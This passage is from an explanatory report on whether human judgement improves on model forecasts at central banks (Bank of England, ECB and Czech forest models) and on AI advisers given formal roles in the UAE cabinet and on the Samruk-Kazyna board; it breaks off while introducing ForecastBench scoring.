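In 2026 Bank of England staff tested this more directly by comparing the forecasts the Bank had published since 2015 with the unadjusted output of COMPASS, its main DSGE model. They also compared the published forecasts with those from a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a statistical model that predicts about twenty economic series from one another's past values, and with simple extrapolation of each series from its own past.

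The table gives the Bank's typical error in percentage points, followed by each method's error as a multiple of the Bank's. A multiple above 1 means the Bank did better.

| 2015–25 | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inflation: Bank's error** | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| COMPASS alone | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| BVAR alone | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
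| **GDP growth: Bank's error** | 1.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| COMPASS alone | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BVAR alone | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Wage growth: Bank's error** | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| COMPASS alone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Unemployment: Bank's error** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Simple extrapolation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Bank of England staff and Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) members estimated current inflation and growth far more accurately than the models did, and forecast them slightly more accurately a year ahead. Beyond a year, their judgement made no measurable difference to accuracy. For inflation two and three years ahead, the horizon the MPC focuses on when it sets interest rates, the Bank's COMPASS model was if anything slightly more accurate without their adjustments.

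The Bank's judgement beat COMPASS on wages because COMPASS forecast them poorly. A year ahead, COMPASS's errors were almost twice as large as the Bank's, but extrapolating wages from their own past was as accurate as the Bank's forecasts.

The comparison is not quite fair to either side. The test used a 2025 version of COMPASS, which staff had rebuilt to treat energy differently after the 2022 inflation, so the mechanical forecasts benefit from hindsight that the MPC did not have. Beyond the current quarter, staff also fed the models their own short-term forecasts, so the "mechanical" results include a good deal of human work. In the current quarter the models ran without that help, which makes the Bank's forecasts look better by comparison. Abiry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from forecast errors* that the test measures the effect of everything the Bank does outside COMPASS,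 including its use of other models, and can't isolate the effect of judgement.

Ten years also contain few independent tests of a three-year forecast. The Bank makes a new forecast every quarter, but the forecasts overlap, so a single shock such as the rise in gas prices spoils a dozen of them. A multiple of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the MPC should have left the inflation forecast to the model.

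An earlier study found much the same pattern. *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts* re-estimated COMPASS and a set of statistical models for every quarter from 2000 to early 2013, using only the data available at the time. According to Bank Underground's *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), every forecast did badly in the financial crisis, but judgement and outside information improved on the models' forecasts, mostly up to a year ahead.

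An outside study, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed those from standard time-series models and were about as good as those of professional forecasters.

### Moving the middle or moving the risks

Committees adjust more than the central forecast. The MPC also used to widen or tilt its fan charts by hand. *Does Judgment Improve Macroeconomic Density Forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2020) examines which adjustments help, using professional forecasts of British growth and inflation that gave a probability for every range of outcomes.

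In one study, researchers treated any difference between forecasters' probabilities and those from a statistical model as judgement. They changed the model's probabilities just enough to match the forecasters' average, then checked whether the hybrid predicted better. To shift only the average, the method multiplies the model's probability of each outcome x by e^(γx) and rescales the total to 1, with γ chosen so that the new average matches the forecasters'. The researchers repeated the test separately for the forecasters' views of how uncertain the outlook was and which side the risks were on.

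The statistical models were hard to improve on overall, but results tended to get better when forecasters moved the average forecast at short horizons or when uncertainty was high. Their judgment about the width of the range made short-term forecasts worse, though it could improve estimates of extreme outcomes further ahead. Their judgment about the balance of risks generally made forecasts worse, except for long-range growth forecasts after the 2008 recession, when the models were slow to adjust after the danger had passed.

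This is uncomfortable for committees because members spend much of their time debating the balance of risks, and the MPC's majority relied on that balance when it outvoted Blanchflower in August 2008. Galvão and colleagues studied professional forecasters, not the MPC, but there is no obvious reason why committee members should be better at judging the balance of risks.

Individuals who depart from a consensus also tend to be less accurate than it is. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, examined economists who send Bloomberg their predictions of US growth. Only 19% predicted the first official estimate more accurately than the median prediction did. The median is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel out. A lone committee member faces roughly the same standard when departing from a baseline that combines several models and many people's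 views.

### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Manufacturers and retailers usually use software to forecast demand for thousands of products, and employees called demand planners then adjust the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Unlike a central bank, these companies had kept both the software's original forecast and the planner's adjusted one.

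In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. The improvement came mainly from the larger adjustments, and small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast when they lowered it than when they raised it, and their upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction.

A planner who changes a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,020 can remove at most 20 units of error, and may well be reacting to random variation in last month's figures or trying to leave a mark on the forecast. A planner who changes 1,000 to 1,600 usually has information that the software lacks, such as a supermarket's agreement to run a promotion. Large adjustments did well because planners had reasons for them, so their success doesn't imply that planners should make every adjustment bigger.

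The upward bias probably reflects what people in a company want to happen. Goodfriend and King suspected something similar at the Riksbank, where an optimistic inflation forecast suited the interest rate the majority wanted.

A sales forecast leads almost automatically to a decision about how much to stock. In *Beyond the Numbers*, a commentary on the Bernanke review, Kourentzes and Fildes stress that central banks have no such formula for turning an inflation forecast into a decision, so it is much harder to say how a good forecast would help them. They still expect central bank forecasters to give new information the wrong weight, as forecasters have done in experiments and at work, and they complain that researchers have barely studied how an organisation's habits and software affect its forecasts.

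### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial, and recommends whether to release them. The judge can overrule it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied such decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023).

Judges' overrides are hard to score because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can know whether that person would have appeared in court. A simple comparison of released defendants would be misleading because judges choose whom to release partly for reasons the data don't record.

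The researchers worked around this by comparing judges, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release far more people than others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group of defendants all have the same risk score. Among those released by a judge who frees 70% of them, 18% later miss court or reoffend. The figure is 20% for a judge who frees 80%, and 22% for one who frees 90%. Because the judges see similar defendants, the trend suggests that about 24% would miss court or reoffend if a judge released everybody. That 24% is an estimate of the risk for the whole group, including the people who stayed in jail.

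After doing this for every risk score, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people as a particular judge, starting with the lowest scores. They could then compare this with the misconduct among the people that judge released. The extrapolation is weakest at its last step, because few or no judges release everyone and the trend might change there.

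Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it. Most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

A court could in principle identify its best judges and give them more freedom, because judges decide so many cases. A monetary policy committee can't do this with its members, because they have too few chances to override a forecast. If a member were right 60% of the time when departing from the forecast, which would be impressive, it would still take around 150 independent overrides to distinguish that member reliably from someone tossing a coin. At four forecasts a year, that would take nearly forty years.

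### People and AI together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

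A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who is worse at the task than the AI still has to decide when to overrule it, which may be as hard as the task itself. Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, and choosing an interest rate is a decision.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. If the pattern holds, human overrides will now make results worse more often, because AI alone does better than people on more tasks. The medical experiments of 2026 are consistent with this so far. Doctors in Everett's trial did better with AI than without it but did not clearly outperform the AI alone, and doctors in Chanda's often rejected AI answers that would have corrected their mistakes.

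The participants in these studies mostly worked alone on short tasks with little feedback. A committee with professional staff and several weeks might do better, but nobody has tested that.

### The case for deferring

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of these comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in only a small minority of studies, even though they often had more information.

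Once someone has read a good forecast, their own opinion can be worthless as a correction even if it is only slightly less accurate. In the weighting formula from the first section, the best weight on the committee's view falls to zero once the correlation r between the two sets of errors reaches m/c, the model's typical error divided by the committee's. The Bank's errors and private forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.97. With errors that similar, a committee whose typical error is just 3% larger than the model's should get no weight.

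Members also can't rely on their sense of when to intervene. The judges who did worse than the algorithm and the planners who nudged their forecasts up presumably thought they had good reasons each time. Anyone can argue at every meeting that this time is different. A committee that always deferred to the model would sometimes make an embarrassing error that everyone in the room could see coming, but a committee that uses its discretion to avoid such errors may make more mistakes in total.

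Deferring would also make forecasts easier to audit. If staff alone are responsible for the number, anyone can check it against the outcome, and staff can learn from the result. When staff and members have both adjusted it, nobody knows whose error it was. The committee would still have to decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation and how much to guard against a disaster, since the forecast doesn't settle either question.

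This is a strong argument, and it is probably right for small adjustments to a forecast two or three years ahead. But it requires the committee to know which forecaster is better, and at the Fed that changed after 2008.

### Overrides worth making

Meehl himself allowed an exception. A formula might reliably predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Fridays, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Knowing about the supermarket promotion is similar, and so was knowing that much of the British economy had closed in the spring of 2020. The forecasts from COMPASS and the statistical models could not reflect the lockdown until it appeared in the data, but the Bank's staff already knew about it, which is why their estimates of current growth were about three times as accurate. Such information is specific, and it usually loses its value within a year as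 the data come to reflect it.

A break in the structure of the economy is a harder case. People ought to have an advantage because the model's equations describe the economy before the break. Binder and Wetzel found that judgement did help more in uncertain times, as did Galvão and colleagues. The Fed's staff were also right to lower their forecasts by hand in 2008, when FRB/US did not include banks. But people can rely on old patterns too. After the crisis, FOMC members expected the recovery to look like earlier ones, while the DSGE model included the break.

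Software can sometimes detect a break as well. Abiry and colleagues describe a method from Castle and others in 2025 that uses a forecaster's recent errors to detect shifts in the trend and correct the next forecast. If inflation repeatedly comes in two points above forecast, the method treats the errors as evidence of a shift rather than chance. It could have made the Bank's inflation forecasts more accurate after the pandemic, when the MPC's own adjustments were too small.

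That leaves feedback, which committees have mostly gone without. Errors can persist without it, as they did in the Bank's unemployment forecasts. An internal evaluation found a persistent bias in them in 2015, but the Bank went on predicting more unemployment than there was over the following decade. Its three-year-ahead forecasts for 2015–19 were too high by one percentage point on average, and their typical error was 1.1 points. Nearly all of that error was therefore repeated overprediction, and subtracting a constant from each forecast would have removed most of it.

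Coroneo wants forecasters to record the reason for each adjustment so that others can later check whether it was sound. The demand planners' companies could also check whether each adjustment made the forecast more accurate, because they had kept the forecasts from before and after it. The Bank can now rerun COMPASS without the adjustments to see their combined effect, but it would need the forecasts from before and after each adjustment to find out which ones improved the forecast.

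## Machine-learning forecasts at the European Central Bank and elsewhere

The Bank of England's forecast combines a model with layers of manual adjustments, and the Bank's staff cannot yet say which ones helped. A model that learns complicated patterns directly from data might need fewer adjustments. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used such a model, called a quantile regression forest, in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022, as Arce, Klieber and colleagues report in the ECB blog post *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (2026).

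*Density forecasts of inflation* (2024), by Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes of the ECB and Inès Moutachaker of Insee, the French statistics office, explains how they built the forest. Most of the ECB's other models are linear. But according to an earlier ECB article on the forest, firms may change their prices much faster and by proportionately more after a large shock. The forest can pick up such patterns without anyone specifying them in advance.

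### How the forest works

The forest starts from a table with one row for each month since December 1991. Each row contains 60 indicators, including wages, commodity prices, interest rates, unemployment and surveys of firms' pricing plans, as well as two recent inflation figures. It also contains inflation over the following three, six, nine or twelve months.

A program builds a decision tree from this table. It searches for the indicator and threshold that best split the months into two groups, so that inflation afterwards was similar for the months within each group. For example, it might separate months with wage growth above 2.5% from the rest. It then splits each group again in the same way, but never leaves fewer than ten months in a group.

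A single tree forecasts badly because it fits chance patterns in past data too closely. The program therefore grows 500 different trees. Each tree uses a random draw of months, with some months repeated and others left out, and each split can use only a random third of the indicators. The trees' errors then differ and partly cancel out.

To forecast, the program runs today's indicators through every tree and finds the past months that end up in the same group as today. Those months share that tree's weight equally, and the program averages the weights over all the trees. The forecast is then a whole distribution:

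chance that inflation is at most q = total weight of the past months that were followed by inflation of q or less

The table shows an invented example with eight past months, two indicators and three trees. For simplicity, every tree uses all eight months and the groups can be small. In the example, wages are growing by 3.2% today, and the balance of firms planning to raise prices is +22.

| Past month | Wage growth | Balance of firms planning price rises | Inflation afterwards | Weight today |
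|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 0 | 0.8% | 0 |
| B | 1.8% | +5 | 1.0% | 0 |
| C | 2.0% | +20 | 1.6% | 0.11 |
| D | 2.2% | +8 | 1.3% | 0 |
| E | 2.9% | +12 | 1.9% | 0.08 |
| F | 3.1% | +25 | 2.6% | 0.36 |
| G | 3.4% | +10 | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| H | 4.0% | +30 | 3.4% | 0.36 |

One tree splits the months at wage growth of 2.5%, which puts today with E, F, G and H, so each gets a quarter of that tree's weight. Another splits them at a balance of +15, which puts today with C, F and H, so each gets a third. The last tree uses both thresholds, which leaves only F and H with half each. The final column averages the weights from the three trees. The median forecast is 2.6%, with an 81% chance of inflation above 2%.

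### Beyond the range of the data

Suppose instead that wages were growing by 8% and the balance was +90. Every tree would still put today in the same group, so the median forecast would still be 2.6%, and the forest would assign zero probability to inflation above 3.4%, the highest figure in the table. A linear model would extend its line and forecast much higher inflation, rightly or wrongly.

The ECB's version avoids this limit only in part. The forest forecasts how much prices will rise over the coming months, but the published inflation rate covers a full year. Six months ahead, half of that year is already in the statistics, so the annual rate can reach a new high even though the forecast half cannot. Twelve months ahead, the whole year is forecast, so this no longer helps. Lenza and colleagues also fit a smooth curve to the forest's output when they score it, and the curve's tail gives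 some probability to inflation outside the historical range. But the centre of the curve still depends on the forest's training data.

The main remedy is newer data. Euro area inflation had passed 10% by the time the ECB started using the forest, so the forest can now produce high forecasts. In tests on earlier data, both the forest and a competing linear model had difficulty with the inflation surge.

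*AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar forest built at the Czech National Bank, whose governor, Aleš Michl, is a co-author. The paper acknowledges a limitation: during the surge of 2021–23, Czech inflation rose above the level that the forest had given it only a 5% chance of exceeding.

Their partial fix replaces the median with a weighted average of five points on the distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The program keeps resetting the weights to those that would have worked best over the previous 12 months. In the invented example, the strongest upward tilt their rules allow would raise the forecast from 2.6% to 2.9%. For monthly Czech inflation six months ahead, the fix reduced the typical error from 0.71 to 0.66 percentage points. But the method can't produce a number outside the historical range, and the upward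 tilt begins only after forecasts have been too low for a while.

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, finds that econometric models, machine learning, surveys and official projections all missed the American inflation surge of 2021. He attributes this more to the calm decades that dominated their data than to the form of the models. A simple equation estimated on the full sample predicted inflation of about 3.5% for 2021. When he corrected a forecast of this kind using its errors from 1978–79, the result was 6.83%, against an actual average of 6.93%.

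That is suspiciously good, since he knew in advance which decade would work. He argues that supply-chain pressure and rising commodity prices already pointed to the 1970s in December 2020. A committee at the time would still have had to pick that decade over more recent episodes in which a jump in oil prices faded. But a member doesn't need to understand the model to ask which past months a forecast relies on. For a forest, staff can answer exactly by listing the months with the most weight.

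### Twenty years of tests and one year of results

Lenza and colleagues tested the forest on 2002–22 by re-estimating it each quarter on data up to that point. The table compares its typical errors, in percentage points, with those of the official projections by staff at the ECB and the euro area's national central banks. Core inflation leaves out energy and food.

| | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
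|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: forest | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 1.97 |
| Inflation: official projection | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| Core inflation: forest | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Core inflation: official projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The forest was about as accurate as the staff six months ahead, but its errors were about a fifth larger than the staff's a year ahead. The forest had the advantage of revised data that nobody had at the time, while the staff could allow for announced tax changes and other news that was not in the 60 indicators.

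The forest also had a mixed record against an average of 500 linear models. It was slightly better on core inflation, but worse on overall inflation nine and twelve months ahead. It did poorly around the financial crisis and well in the years of low inflation before Covid. Lenza and colleagues conclude that the forest should complement the existing models rather than replace them. Its forecasts stop at twelve months, so they don't cover the second and third years, when a change in interest rates has much of its effect.

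Results from other countries vary as much. According to the literature review in *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), random forests beat standard benchmarks for American inflation but forecast it poorly in 2020–22, and their advantage was smaller in Canada. Blaha and colleagues cite studies in which simpler regressions did better than random forests for Britain and Japan.

Those tests were all done after the fact. Arce and colleagues also assess the forest in use, by comparing its ranges for core inflation in 2025 with the official projections made around the same time. Each range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so it should contain the outcome about two times in three. In the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, which signalled that inflation might be higher than projected. Inflation exceeded the projection by 0.2 percentage points both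 times. The projection was closer to the outcome when it was nearer the middle of the range.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two warnings that pointed up or down at random would both be right one time in four. An error of 0.2 points is also ordinary, since the staff's typical error for core inflation three months ahead was 0.22 points over 2002–22. If the forest did detect something real in 2025, it was small.

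A later version of Lenza and colleagues' study covers the forest's warnings from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, so there are about three years of use to examine. Lenza and Paredes, who built the model, also co-wrote the blog post with Óscar Arce, who runs the ECB's economics department. Nothing suggests that they chose the numbers unfairly, but a test by people who had no part in building the forest would be more convincing.

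### Which indicator moved the forecast?

A committee will want to know why the forecast changed. Economists who use forest models usually explain this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a forecast, the method divides the difference between today's forecast and the average one among the indicators.

The invented example has only two indicators, so the calculation is short. Leaving an indicator out means averaging the forest's forecasts over that indicator's past values. The figures below use the mean forecast rather than the median.

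| Indicators used | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.84% |
| Wage growth only | 2.24% |
| Pricing plans only | 2.15% |
| Both | 2.68% |

Wage growth adds 0.40 points if it is included first and 0.53 if pricing plans are already included. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.46. The same calculation gives pricing plans 0.38, and the two values add up to the whole difference of 0.84 points. With 60 indicators there are more than a billion billion combinations, so the software uses the structure of the trees to shorten the calculation.

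These numbers describe how the forest produced its forecast, not what caused inflation. Two of Lenza and colleagues' results show the difference.

The three-month Euribor, a short-term interest rate, contributed more than any other indicator to the six-month forecasts of both overall and core inflation. Higher rates went with higher forecasts, probably because interest rates tend to be high when people expect inflation and the central bank is trying to restrain it. A committee member who read the attribution as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that raising interest rates creates inflation. For the same reason, the forest can't show what would happen if the committee changed its rate, and members still need a structural model for that.

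Energy is the other case. The forest's forecasts rose in 2021 and 2022 mostly because of inflation expectations and producer prices, and commodity prices contributed almost nothing. When the ECB's economists explained their own forecast errors in those years, they attributed much of the initial surge in inflation to energy. Both accounts can be right. Lenza and colleagues suggest that the measures of expectations already reflected the news about commodity prices, so those prices added little to the forecast. When indicators move together, a decomposition can attribute the forecast to any of them. Blaha and colleagues found the same pattern in the Czech data and call their decomposition descriptive rather than causal.

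Arce and colleagues are less careful on this point. They write that the forest "provides explanations" of how inflation evolves from its core determinants, and that wages and firms' selling price expectations were the key forces behind revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025. A policymaker could easily conclude from this that wages were pushing inflation up, which may well be true but needs other evidence.

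### What the Governing Council sees

The ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, consists of the bank's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks. The best public evidence of what the Council sees comes from slides that Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, used in May for *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026). Their footer refers to the Council's meeting of 29–30 April, but Lane had updated some of the data since, so the Council's version may have differed a little.

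One slide plots the forest's median forecasts of overall and core inflation to the end of 2026, inside two shaded ranges. The same charts show the staff's March projections and a survey of private forecasters. Another slide shows the forest's medians for goods and services inflation next to what businesses report paying for their inputs. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduces an earlier chart of Lane's that divides movements in inflation among wages, producer prices, expectations and real activity.

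This is a sensible way to present a forecast that members can't inspect, because any member can see when the forest and the staff disagree and ask about it. But the chart in the May slides starts in March 2026, so it doesn't show how often earlier ranges contained the outcome. It also doesn't show which past months the forecast relies on.

Giving members the model itself would help less. The 500 trees could together contain some 18,000 groups of months, and no single tree matters much. Staff with the same data and the same random draws can reproduce the output exactly, and anyone with the dated forecasts can measure their accuracy. A member who wanted to inspect the model would do better to start with the list of 60 indicators, which people chose largely on the basis of a conventional theory linking inflation to unemployment, costs and expectations.

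### Less need for judgement?

Arce and colleagues remark in a footnote that models like the forest may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where experts use their judgement to compensate for the limitations of traditional models. The Bank of England's experience makes this attractive, because a model that learned the corrections staff keep making by hand would save them work and leave a clearer record.

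Lenza and colleagues have some evidence that the forest does this. They measured how far the forest's forecasts and the official projections each departed from the average of the linear models. The departures had a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months ahead, and 0.3 at longer horizons. Since the staff's models are mostly linear, the researchers infer that the staff's judgement adds a mild nonlinearity similar to the forest's.

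The evidence is weaker than it looks because both sets of departures are measured from the same linear forecast. When that forecast is unusually high or low, it pushes both sets in the same direction, which produces some correlation by itself. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.4 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in the staff's departures unexplained.

Judgement also includes knowledge of events that are not yet in the data. When Insee's forecasters predicted French inflation a month ahead, they had early estimates of energy and food prices that a French version of the forest lacked. The forest's typical error was about seven times theirs, and it was slower to react after Russia invaded Ukraine. Learning more from past patterns would not have closed that gap, but giving the forest the same early estimates might have narrowed it.

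Even if the forest can replace some judgement, using it that way could make it less useful as a warning. Arce and colleagues treat a gap between the forest and the official projection as a sign of risk. That works best if staff make the projection independently. But the ECB also uses the forest to help produce its short-term inflation forecast, and the gap shrinks as staff adjust their projection towards it. A small gap could then mean that two separate methods agree, or only that staff had already looked at the forest. In the weighting formula, the two sets of errors would become more correlated, so the second forecast would add less.

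The ECB could guard against this by recording the staff's number before anyone sees the forest's.

### The Czech National Bank's GDP model

The Czech National Bank has compared economists with a forest model more directly. Michl described the comparison in a November 2026 lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. The task is to estimate GDP growth in the current quarter, before official figures are available, from dozens of early indicators, including weekly data on electricity consumption and truck traffic.

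According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has compared its economists' forecasts with a machine-learning model's live since 2023, with both made from the same data on the same day. The economists, who combined all of the bank's models with their own judgement, had an average error of 0.21 percentage points. The model, a single random forest of 1,000 trees run without human intervention, had an average error of 0.22.

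Michl concluded that the machine alone was already as good as the economists with all their models, and predicted that it would soon be better. He is probably right that it is already as good at this task. A difference of 0.01 points over at most fifteen quarters could easily be chance, and the forest needs far less labour. But the bank began adding machine learning to the process in 2023, so the economists may have used the forest's output in their own forecast. If so, the test can't show how well they would have done without it.

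The Czech test also favours the model, because truck traffic and power generation already reflect the economic activity it has to measure. The Bank of England's staff clearly beat their models at the same task, but over a period that included a lockdown. The Czech comparison starts after the pandemic, and it does not test forecasts of GDP two years ahead or of a quarter in which a government suddenly closes shops.

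Michl has also warned against relying too heavily on forecasting models, an error he said the car industry calls "automation complacency", according to MNI's *CNB*. He was criticising the bank's DSGE model, but the warning applies equally to a forest model that has forecast well.

### Who answers for the forecast?

Central banks generally present these tools as aids to people who remain in charge. *Artificial intelligence in central banks* discusses a survey by the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians at the Bank for International Settlements. It finds that AI has become strategically important to central banks, which are introducing rules and controls alongside it. Computing power is a costly constraint. A survey like this can show that banks have such rules, but it is unlikely to show whether a rate-setter has ever rejected a model's output because of them.

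The ECB has said that humans must remain firmly in control, and Michl told his audience in Kyoto that "the judge remains human". Elisa Mustacchi doubts that this settles the matter. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026), published on the political science blog The Loop, argues that a system can shape which risks and scenarios people consider, and so influence a decision without making it. A Council member may be free to vote either way and still have taken their main concern from a shaded range on a chart.

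She therefore wants accountability to start before the vote. When AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anybody questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't ask for every model to be public. She worries that people may know who is formally responsible for a decision without being able to say whose reasoning led to it.

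Central banks arguably had this problem long before machine learning. In December 2007 the Fed's staff lowered their forecast by an amount that Stockton called guesswork and that nobody could reproduce. The Riksbank's majority may have used an inflation forecast that it didn't believe. By comparison, a forest model is easy to audit, because staff can regenerate its output for any date and see which months and indicators produced it.

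Mustacchi's argument is stronger when applied to what happens after the program has run. An economist sees that the forest's median is 0.2 points above the draft projection, looks at the wage data again and raises the projection by 0.1. The change is reasonable, and the economist can justify it without mentioning the forest. Unless somebody records the forest's role, neither the Council nor a later reviewer can tell that it influenced the projection.

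Keeping people in control can also make forecasts less accurate, which the banks do not mention in their assurances. If Michl is right that the machine will soon forecast better than his economists, their corrections will more often make its forecasts worse, as happened on average in the experiments where the AI was better than the people working with it. There can still be good reasons to let people overrule it, because somebody has to explain the decision to parliament and notice when the economy has left the range of the data. But the bank would then be accepting some loss of accuracy in ordinary quarters, and it could estimate that loss only by recording the forest's original forecast alongside the economists' revised one.

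## Language models as advisers to committees

The ECB's forest produces a range of inflation figures, and a person writes the briefing that explains them. A language model can also draft that briefing, recommend a decision and answer members' questions about it. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it further to respond to requests. Two governments have already given an AI adviser a formal place among their decision-makers.

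### The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which reviews policies for the cabinet, and the board of every federal body and government company. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time and giving technical advice, and does not mention a vote. The government had already tried an AI adviser in the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*.

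The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the appointment in the present tense, but this one-sentence official page is weak evidence that every board uses the system.

In September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised AI advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare the proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions.

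The approved list keeps out unreliable material, but it also limits what the advisers can warn about. If nothing on the list criticizes a policy, ministers will probably not hear any criticism of it.

At the same meeting, the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, to keep work going and speed it up. This role sounds closer to deciding than to advising. In December, a decree-law required human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and barred AI from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

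Mustacchi worried less about who decides, which the law settles, than about influence before the vote. When Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first met with an AI platform in September, AI tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The Ministerial Development Council is in an awkward position because it has an AI adviser and also helps to decide how much AI everyone else uses. Since April, under a new name, it has supervised the spread of AI through the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

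None of these announcements includes an actual recommendation, or a case in which ministers rejected one. Outsiders therefore have nothing to score.

### The board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large parts of the country's oil, mining, railway and power industries. Its *First in the Region* (2025) reports that the fund introduced an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, AlemLLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. It attended its first meeting on 17 October 2025, when the prime minister chaired the board's review of nine months of results, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

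Later documents are less clear about SKAI's status. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent directors it names. A draft listing document for the fund's railway company, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". KASE, the Kazakh stock exchange, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board consists of eight people, a total that includes SKAI.

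The board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters. Samruk-Kazyna states that SKAI had taken part in six meetings by the time of the fund's annual report for that year. The fund has announced that SKAI can vote, but no public document shows whether or how it has voted.

Calling SKAI "independent" also overstates its separation from the fund's management. The board oversees management, but the fund runs SKAI on its own computers using its own records. A director who used SKAI to challenge management would be relying on a system and documents that the fund controls. Comparing a new decision with seventeen years of past ones mostly shows whether it is consistent with them, not whether the past decisions turned out well.

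Fergana News reported that some critics called the appointment "a publicity stunt", though one expert thought well-organised training data could make SKAI useful. The same article cites a precedent from 2014, when the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Samruk-Kazyna got a new head and Kazakhstan's president called for major reform. SKAI's place in the reformed fund is uncertain.

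### Forecasting questions that are still open

Neither government has published its adviser's forecasts, so the evidence on how well language models forecast comes from public contests. The most useful is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, it tests models on hundreds of questions, such as whether an economic series will be higher on a given date. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are asked, so the models cannot have had access to them.

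Models give a probability for each question, and the institute scores them with the Brier score:

score = average of (probability − outcome)²

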